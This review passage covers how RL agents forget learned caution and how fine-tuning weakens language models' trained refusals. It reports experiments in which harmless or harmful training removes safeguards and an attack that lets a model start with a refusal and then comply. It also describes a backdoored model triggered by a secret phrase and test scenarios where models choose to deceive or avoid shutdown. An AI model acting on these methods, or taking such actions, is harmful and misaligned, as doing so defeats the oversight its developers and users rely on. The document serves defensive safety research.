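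Some caution should last better than this suggests, because an agent that walks along a cliff edge gets daily practice at turning away from it. An agent is most likely to forget its caution about hazards it stays far away from.

### Forgetting a disaster by avoiding it

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had already described this problem for disasters in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They studied deep Q-networks, which do Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table and train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences. After a few disasters, the agent learns to avoid them. New disasters then stop entering the buffer, and the old ones eventually drop out. Once the network no longer trains on any disasters, its value estimates for the dangerous states can drift upwards until the agent returns to them.

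In a simple game built to show how agents can forget their caution, a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The agent quickly learned to stop in time, but with further training it came to move uphill from every position. A larger penalty for falling doesn't solve the problem, because the penalties leave the agent's buffer of past experience along with the falls. The agent can then relearn to stop in time only by falling again.

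Another experiment suggests that continued learning, and not just random exploration, leads agents to repeat catastrophic mistakes. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an overseer blocked an agent's catastrophic moves in Pong, yet the agent kept attempting them about once every hundred episodes. These attempts became less frequent only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero.

Avoidance preserves fear in animals such as Solomon's dogs, which kept jumping long after the shocks had ended. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue's weight doesn't change while the cue is absent. But in a network with shared weights, learning about other inputs can change the response to an absent hazard, so a network that avoids a hazard can lose its aversion to it. Brains are networks too, so they must protect old fears somehow. Dedicated cells in the amygdala and the replay of old experiences could both help.

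Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network that predicts danger. Whenever a disaster happens, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe buffer. The second network trains on equal numbers from each, so danger never becomes a negligible part of its data. Its output $F$, the predicted probability that disaster is close, lowers the value that the main network learns:

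$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

On the hill, with $\lambda$ set to 40 and the five states before each fall counted as dangerous, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, counting five states made the fear begin too late for the agent to recover, and counting twenty worked better. Replaying the disasters more often to an ordinary agent did not help.

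An agent can remember a danger and still risk it for a reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, agents with the danger predictor scored more points but died about as often as agents without it. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agents were trading lives for points, which would mean they had outweighed the danger rather than forgotten it. The robot system in *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) avoids this kind of trade by letting a separate recovery policy choose the action whenever its danger estimate passes a threshold.

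### Replaying old data

Engineers have several more general ways to stop a network from forgetting. The most direct is to keep training it on old data. Wołczyk and colleagues recorded the pretrained agent's choices in a sample of old states, then penalised the network during fine-tuning whenever its choices in those states changed. This worked best in Montezuma's Revenge and in a four-stage task for a simulated robot arm, where the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time.

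A simulated parking experiment in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that what an agent remembers can depend closely on the data it still has stored. The agent trained on four kinds of parking for 500,000 steps each, with a buffer that held a million steps. It could still do the first kind while it learned the second, but it started to forget once the buffer was full and new data began to replace the old.

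Large pretrained robot models may need to revisit very little old data to retain earlier skills. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained two such models on ten tasks in sequence. Without replay, the average success rate on earlier tasks in one set fell by about 70 to 75 percentage points. Replaying 20% of the old data almost eliminated this drop, and 2% was sometimes enough, so the resistance claimed in the title depends on replay. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also reports severe forgetting when robot models simply learn to copy one set of real-world demonstrations after another.

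Replay protects only what the sample contains, and a random sample of a careful agent's experience contains few close calls, so someone has to add them deliberately. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), simulated agents that had to avoid a predator did best when half of their replayed experiences were bad ones. Wołczyk's method doesn't require repeating the accident, because the old agent's choice at the cliff edge is enough.

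### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old data during the new training. After the first task, it estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ was, then adds a penalty for changing it:

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$. $F_i$ is the weight's importance, measured by how sensitive the old policy's choices were to it, averaged over a sample of the old task. Situations missing from the sample don't count toward $F_i$.

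The formula can also protect a more cautious agent less. Suppose one weight sets the log odds of crossing a hazard. If the old agent crossed with probability $p$, the importance of that weight is $p(1-p)$. The penalty for changing the weight until the agent crosses half the time is about $0.22\lambda$ if the agent used to cross one time in ten, but only $0.02\lambda$ if it used to cross one time in a thousand. The more cautious agent gets about a ninth of the protection because its choices barely respond to small changes in the weight, so the formula gives the weight little importance.

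EWC helped in Montezuma's Revenge but did poorly in NetHack. It reduced forgetting slightly in one robot model and not at all in the other.

### Anchoring to the old policy

Another protection is to penalize the agent for departing from its old policy, as the KL penalty does. The more cautious the old agent was, the larger the penalty for becoming less cautious. If the new agent crosses half the time, the KL divergence is 0.5 if the old agent crossed one time in ten and 2.8 if it crossed one time in a thousand.

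The anchor can fail because of where it applies. Wołczyk and colleagues tested a version that compares the old and new policies only in states the agent currently visits. It gave the best score in NetHack but struggled to preserve the agent's skill at the box-pushing puzzle, which the agent didn't reach early in training. Replay preserved that skill because the old data included the puzzle. The anchor failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task, where it held the agent to its old behaviour in states that the old policy had never learned to handle. This kind of anchor also would not cover a hazard that the agent stays away from.

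A stricter limit on how far the new policy can move from the old one can guarantee a bound on the risk of violations. *SPoRt* (2025) caps the new policy's probability of each action at $\alpha$ times the old policy's. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the probability of a violation is then at most $\alpha^T$ times what it was under the old policy. If that was one in 10,000 and $\alpha=1.1$, the bound is 1.2% for 50 steps. For 100 steps it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

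### Why learning from one's own attempts forgets less

How much a model forgets also depends on the fine-tuning method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy examples from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in a language model that learned mathematics, science questions or tool use, and in a robot model that learned to pick up a can. They then tested unrelated older abilities, such as the robot's ability to open and close drawers. When both methods reached the same success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the old abilities, even without a KL penalty.

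They argue that a task usually has many good solutions, and that on-policy learning finds one close to what the model already does. They tested this by training a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, where answering with any digit of the right kind counted as correct. Supervised labels trained the network to give an arbitrary choice of digits, while reinforcement learning strengthened whichever correct answers it was already likely to give. The KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate task, recognising clothes. In language models it explained 71%. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

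Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to limit forgetting. When the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original answers, supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple classifier, how supervised examples can cause forgetting even when they are all correct, because the model also learns their style.

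*Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so keeping the new policy close to the old one on the new task does not reliably prevent forgetting. It is probably even less reliable for preserving caution, since the new task may contain no hazard on which to compare the policies. If every good solution to the new task requires crossing a hazard, on-policy learning will also lead the agent to cross it. The agents that forgot how to avoid the holes in the ice had trained with PPO, a standard on-policy method.

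### Counting accidents as well as successes

Success rates are a poor measure of safety. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), fifteen robot policies succeeded on more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet they did something unsafe, such as pressing too hard or disturbing other objects, in 18–28% of episodes. An experimenter has to measure violations directly to find out whether an agent has kept its caution.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on the frozen lake, a 4-by-4 grid, with ten training runs for each method. All the agents started out safe, and their input identified which lake they were on. The table shows their behaviour on the original lake after training on the new one.

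| Further training | Safe choices in squares next to a hole | Attempts without a fall | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% |
| PPO with weights confined to a safe region | 100% | 100% | 90% |

All the retrained agents mastered the new lake. The difference can be as large as 88% versus 10% because one wrong choice among eight squares would give 88%, and a single wrong choice on the agent's route is enough to make it fall every time.

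The reverse happened in another grid world, where agents collected apples and had to avoid poisoned ones. After ordinary retraining, they would have chosen safely in only 93% of risky states, but they never took a poisoned apple because their routes didn't pass through the other 7%. An experimenter who only watched them would have concluded that their caution was intact.

The method in the last row starts from a list of every risky state and its safe actions. It then calculates a range for each weight within which the network is certain to prefer a safe action in every listed state. After each training update, the method moves any weight outside its range back to the edge. A large enough reward can override EWC's penalty, but not these limits. The guarantee requires a complete list of risky states, which is feasible on a small grid but much harder for a robot in a kitchen. It also covers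 only the original task, and only an agent that always takes its preferred action.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that had to turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, without tipping over a coffee mug. The rule about the mug never changed. An arm trained with CPO, a method that limits expected violations, still had a burst of violations when it switched from the faucet to the button, and a similar burst when it returned to the button later. The second burst is better evidence of forgetting because the arm had already practised that task, whereas the first could have come from unfamiliar movements.

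Combining EWC with a penalty for violations in the reward prevented the bursts. But that arm succeeded on only 14% of attempts, compared with 85% for CPO, so it may have avoided spilling coffee partly by doing little. The same combination worked better in two simulated running robots that had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. In one of them, it reduced the violation score from 6,423 with EWC alone to 393, though the robot also earned about a fifth less reward. With EWC alone, nothing had taught the robots the speed limit, so they had no caution to preserve.

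The penalty worked only when it was part of the reward. When the researchers added it to the training loss instead, the results matched those without a penalty to the last digit. This would happen if the penalty entered the loss as a fixed number that changing the weights couldn't reduce.

There is also some evidence from a physical robot. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Josifovski, Gu and colleagues trained an arm in simulation to reach four targets without turning its joints too far. The arm then continued learning on one target at a time, while EWC protected its policy and a separate estimate of danger kept adapting. According to the review *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), the arm forgot less and its average violations stayed under control in the conditions tested. The arm received the same danger signal throughout,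 unlike an agent whose new task contains no trace of the old hazard.

Violation counts can also mislead, because a robot that does nothing commits no violations. *MANIGUARD* (2026) fine-tuned three robot models on demonstrations with safety labels. The overall violation rate of one, SmolVLA, rose from 16.8% to 37.3% because the training made it more active, which gave it more chances to do harm. Among episodes in which the robot engaged with its task, the rate fell for all three models.

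A robot may also have had no caution to begin with. In *HazardArena* (2026), a real robot arm fine-tuned only on harmless tasks completed 46.0% of them and 39.6% of closely matched hazardous tasks, such as mixing cleaning products. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut the hazardous figure to 0.4% without reducing success on the harmless tasks. Without a test of the same arm before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the training removed any caution.

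Even when an agent no longer behaves cautiously, some of its caution may remain in the weights. The large robot models that seemed to have lost their earlier skills recovered them after a few steps of fine-tuning, so the training had not fully erased them. An experimenter could test caution the same way, by returning the retrained agents to the original lake and comparing how many times they and new agents fall before they learn to be safe. Outside a simulation, though, even one fall may be unacceptable.

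## Do language models keep their trained refusals through further training?

Further training often weakens a language model's refusals, even when every example is harmless. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on whether the examples teach the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

A trained refusal is the closest thing a language model has to an installed aversion, but the two differ. A model can't avoid the training that might change it, whereas a mouse can run to its shelter. Later training also usually lacks the reward that taught the model to refuse, so nothing renews the refusal as a fresh shock renews a rat's fear. A refusal is a pattern in what the model writes, stored in its policy, and may involve nothing like dislike.

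### The first warning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Another model rated their replies to 330 harmful requests. The share of replies with the worst harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect. Fine-tuning on a small number of openly harmful examples raised the share to at least 80% in both models.

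Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why further training on harmless data might weaken a model's refusals. The model might forget its safety training, as neural agents forget their caution when they learn a new task. Or learning to be helpful might conflict directly with refusing.

### Training against the refusal

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps separate these two explanations. They rewrote each of 100 harmless requests in four ways, which made the model increasingly likely to refuse it, but kept the original, harmless answer. A rewritten request might mention "malicious computer programs", while the answer still explained the difference between a virus and a worm.

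They then trained four copies of a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, each on one of the four sets. Before this training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the sets. Another model scored each trained copy's replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, in the same order. The model had scored 1.01 before this training, and a copy trained on the original requests scored 1.00.

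If the model were merely forgetting, all of these copies should have lost about the same amount of safety. They learned the same answers from the same number of examples in the same number of steps, and none of them practised refusing. They differed mainly in how often the training replaced a refusal with an answer.

A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the model has a general readiness to refuse, which shifts the log odds of refusing every request. If it refuses a training request with probability $p$, then training it to answer reduces the loss

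$$-\log(1-p)$$

and the slope of this loss with respect to the log odds is exactly $p$. Each example therefore lowers the readiness to refuse in proportion to how likely the model was to refuse it. A request that the model refuses 88% of the time has about 15 times the effect of one it refuses 6% of the time, and a request it always answers has no effect. The Rescorla-Wagner rule likewise weakens only a fear that the animal expresses. The measured scores follow this pattern only roughly, because more than half of the total rise had already appeared in the second set.

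The change also has to generalise to harmful requests. In another comparison, the model initially refused 94% of one set of harmless requests and 91% of another. After training on the first set, it answered only 5% of harmful requests without refusing, but after training on the second it answered 69%. An easily recognised, superficial feature had triggered the refusals in the first set, so the model could learn to ignore that feature and otherwise refuse as before. Similarly, a rat that learns a tone is safe in one chamber can attribute part of that safety to the chamber. Both sets contained about the same number of refusals to correct, so the loss of refusals on harmful requests is less likely to have come simply from larger changes to the weights.

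Wang and colleagues found the same kind of damage in three models after training them on 1,000 rewritten requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.82 after this training, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary requests. It refused only 3.5% of new harmless requests, about the same as before, so its general behaviour had not collapsed.

The evidence is limited because the team ran each of the four matched sets only once and all three models are small. Their most direct control also failed. They paired the rewritten requests with refusals instead of answers, expecting the model to stay safe. It refused every harmful request, but it also refused 66.5% or 100% of harmless ones, depending on the version. With so many refusals, the team can't tell from this control whether the direction of training was what mattered.

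Ordinary data did much less damage here than in 2023, but that doesn't mean newer models are immune. Wang's team trained small add-on matrices on at most 1,000 ordinary examples, whereas Qi's team had retrained all of Llama-2's weights. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two recent models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in one model and from 3.2% to 9.8% in the other.

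### Refusal in the first few words

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why refusals are so fragile. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer. In their tests, 96.1% of Llama-2's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they compared the model's predictions on harmful answers with those of the version without safety training, the two also differed far more in the first few tokens than in later ones.

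The chance that a model gives a complete harmful answer is the chance that it begins one multiplied by the chance that it then finishes. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and finishes 90% of those it begins. It then gives a complete harmful answer 0.09% of the time. If training raises only the chance of beginning, to 90%, the model gives a complete harmful answer 81% of the time.

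This fits what happened when Qi's team trained Llama-2 on harmful examples. The opening tokens changed most, and compliance rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this shallowness as a known property of current models. It avoids this by training a model to assess each request before answering, which spreads the effect of safety training over the whole assessment.

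### A pull back towards pretraining

Another explanation concerns the amount of data behind each behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, an effect they call elasticity. They treat the model as a device for compressing its training data and ask how well it still fits each earlier dataset $D_i$ after a small amount of new training. In their theory, the loss of fit is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset:

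$$|D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D_i)\approx\text{constant}$$

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares pretraining and safety training to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, further training worsens the model's fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. In the paper's experiments, safety-trained models lost performance quickly until they were close to their pretrained behaviour, then changed more slowly. This pattern was stronger in larger models and after more pretraining.

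The theory assumes the model fits all the datasets together, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the newest one. Dataset size also can't explain Wang's result, because the four sets of rewritten requests were the same size.

Bach and colleagues looked for a pull back toward pretraining in individual examples. They sorted harmless examples by how much each would change the model's weights. Models trained on the examples with the largest changes ended up closer to their pretrained versions, and further from their safety-trained versions, than models trained on examples in the middle of the range. But the Llama model remained much closer to its safety-trained version than to its pretrained one. The direction of the changes was weaker evidence, since it matched a return to pretraining only in the last layer, with modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41.

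Many of the examples that caused the largest changes called for very short answers, which these wordy models would not normally give. This complicates Wang's account, because training a model to be brief isn't obviously training it not to refuse. Training for brevity might still weaken refusals if they are among the longer replies it makes less likely, but that is speculation.

### Displaced directions inside the model

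A third explanation concerns the model's internal activity. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends on movement along a single direction in this space. Researchers later found several related directions.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured how these directions change during fine-tuning. If $B_0$ holds the $k$ original refusal directions and $B_t$ holds those found after some training, their measure of drift is

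$$1-\frac1k\,\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\rVert_*$$

For a single direction, drift is one minus the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions. A rotation of 30 degrees gives a drift of 0.13, and 60 degrees gives 0.5. When Asif and Amiri trained a model on a few harmful examples, drift increased, harmful requests activated the original directions less strongly, and the model complied more often. They conclude that general forgetting doesn't adequately explain the change. Drift and compliance rose together, but the measurements don't show that one caused the other, and this experiment covers only training on harmful data.

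Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, recorded how a model's weights move during harmful training and during extra safety training, and used these movements to define a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. When they then trained the model on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction but hardly at all along the safety direction. This is some evidence against the idea that further training simply moves the weights back toward their pretrained values, which should have partly reversed the changes made by safety training.

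The weights moved fastest at the beginning, when the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. A possible reason is that the same drop in the log odds of refusal changes the refusal rate much less when the rate is near 100%. A model that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests has log odds of 6.9. If training lowers them by 3, the model still refuses 98%. Lowering them by another 3 brings the rate to 71%, and a further 3 brings it to 11%. A developer who tested refusals only early in training could therefore miss most of the damage.

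These explanations can all be true. A displaced internal direction could make the first words of a refusal less likely, and pretraining could then determine what the model writes instead.

### Erased or suppressed?

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. If fine-tuning damages the representation of harmfulness, the model needs more or better safety data. If it damages only the link from that representation to refusal, repairing the link could be enough.

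There is good evidence that models can still recognise harm. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three code-writing models complied with most harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. Yet when given one harmful and one harmless request, a simple classifier that read only the models' internal activity could still pick out the harmful one more than 97% of the time. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of harm become clearer as an answer continues, well past the point where a model normally refuses.

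But a model can recognise harm without having an aversion to it. A model that had never learned to refuse might pass the same test, because pretraining teaches models a great deal about what is dangerous. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* also cautions that it used a newly trained classifier for each model, so the original safety mechanism may have changed.

A few examples can restore refusals that further training has weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 50 safety examples restored them after training on 5,000 harmless ones. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that a single safety example fully restored refusals in five models without making the models less useful. This resembles the fast relearning of an extinguished fear. To show that some of the original refusal training survived, though, an experimenter would have to give the same examples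 to a model that had never learned to refuse. If that model learned just as quickly, the speed would show only that refusing is easy to learn.

The same problem affects *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which describes a model that complied with 85.70% of harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. When the experimenters supplied the opening words of a refusal, compliance fell to 34.85% with no further training. The paper argues that the model must have kept its knowledge about safety, because a fixed phrase contains none. But a model can evidently continue a refusal just because its training text contained many of them. Qi and colleagues (2024) had already supplied the opening words of a refusal to a version of Llama-2 without any safety training, and its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

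The later experiment includes a more informative comparison, with a second version of the model that had received much more safety training before the same harmless fine-tuning. This version complied with 59.60% of harmful requests, but with 2.12% when given the opening words. Both versions had the same fine-tuning and were given the same opening words, so some effect of the earlier safety training probably survived.

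On balance, the evidence suggests that fine-tuning weakens the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, rather than erasing the refusal completely. In the inequality $gA>B$, this looks like a fall in the gate $g$. The comparison with the mouse's vLGN is loose, though, because fine-tuning may have changed the recognition, the refusal and the link between them.

Restoring refusals may also leave other damage in place. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small model that handles images and text on data about racial stereotypes. Its replies to unrelated questions became harmful too. When harmful examples made up 10% of the data, its misalignment score rose from 1.37 to 39.12 out of 100. Retraining on harmless answers substantially reduced this harmful disposition, which was itself installed by training,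 but didn't remove it.

### What defences cost

The most obvious defence is to mix safety examples into the new data, but this helped only partly when Qi and colleagues tried it in 2023. Qi's 2024 method instead limits how far predictions for the first five tokens of an answer can move from the original model's predictions. Bach's method leaves out the training examples that would change the weights most.

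| Defence | Harmful replies without it | Harmful replies with it | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 safety examples added to Alpaca (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 31.8% | 22.1% | Not measured |
| Limit on the first five tokens, summarising dialogue (Llama-2) | 23.4% | 3.2% | Summary score fell from 51.7 to 50.1 |
| Limit on the first five tokens, school mathematics (Llama-2) | 3.3% | 2.0% | Accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4% |
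| Examples that cause medium changes, instead of random ones (Qwen-2.5-7B) | 12.7% | 5.8% | Extra computation to sort the examples |
| Examples that cause small changes, instead of medium ones (three models) | 6.0–18.3% | 3.0–13.3% | 0.8–1.9 points of task performance |

The limit on opening tokens was a worthwhile trade-off for summaries but not for mathematics, where it reduced the model's gain from training by about a quarter. It also protects only the opening of a response, and Wang's team cites an attack that gets past such defences by letting the model begin with a refusal and then comply.

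Asif and Amiri penalise changes along the refusal directions and leave the model free to change in others. They report compliance rates close to those of the original models and competitive performance on the new tasks. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing the model after fine-tuning by copying the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned weights. This requires a saved copy of the original model.

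A standard filter for harmful content flagged none of the rewritten training examples in Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, so filtering the data would not have prevented the damage. A developer could instead run the original model on the new requests and look for any it refuses that have answers in the dataset. There may be good reason to keep some of these examples. A hospital, for instance, might want to train a model to stop needlessly refusing medical questions. Wang's results suggest that this could also weaken refusals the hospital wants to keep, so the hospital should test the model on harmful requests afterwards.

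Even that test can miss deliberate tampering. In 2023, Qi's team built a model that gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests without a secret phrase and 63.3% of requests with it.

### Dispositions from pretraining

If later training pulls a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, developers might do better to install good dispositions during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a version of this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

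A model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. On questions from sources the documents hadn't covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. Both models then received the same further training, which included ordinary safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9% of the time. The documents reduced average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

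A disposition from pretraining can last through a normal round of later training. But the safety examples in that training were mostly about misuse, such as dangerous requests from users, and didn't directly train against the disposition. The experiment also measured choices between described actions, not refusals. Tice and colleagues report that the benefit survived some further training on harmless data but did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on narrowly harmful data.

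Bad dispositions from pretraining didn't last as well. A model whose pretraining included documents about misaligned AI at first made bad choices 51% of the time, compared with 45% for a model with ordinary pretraining. After both had the same later training, the first model did better than the second. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, how long a disposition lasts doesn't depend only on how early the model acquired it.

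Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested refusals more directly. They inserted a short judgement, safe or unsafe, after every passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text, so that the model learned to check what it had just written. A comparison model learned the same habit only after pretraining. Both kept refusing after harmless fine-tuning. During harmful fine-tuning, the comparison model soon lost the habit, while the model that learned it during pretraining kept it much better. That model had also received far more of this training, so the amount may have mattered as much as the timing.

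They also tested whether removing dangerous material from pretraining could make a model safe. In an artificial world of drugs and their effects, they removed all instructions for causing a harmful outcome. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of harmful questions, because it could work out the answers from safe facts. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes brought that share close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from about 73% to 54%. A model that checked its own writing answered only 2.2% of the harmful questions and kept its accuracy.

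In the tests with real text, the protection depended on two measures taken by the company that runs the model. It added a few examples from the model's own earlier fine-tuning to each customer's training data, and it made every reply begin with a safety check. With both measures, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, Li and colleagues measured 20.75% and 79.5%. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out both measures, so this kind of pretraining offered openly released models little protection against deliberate harmful training.
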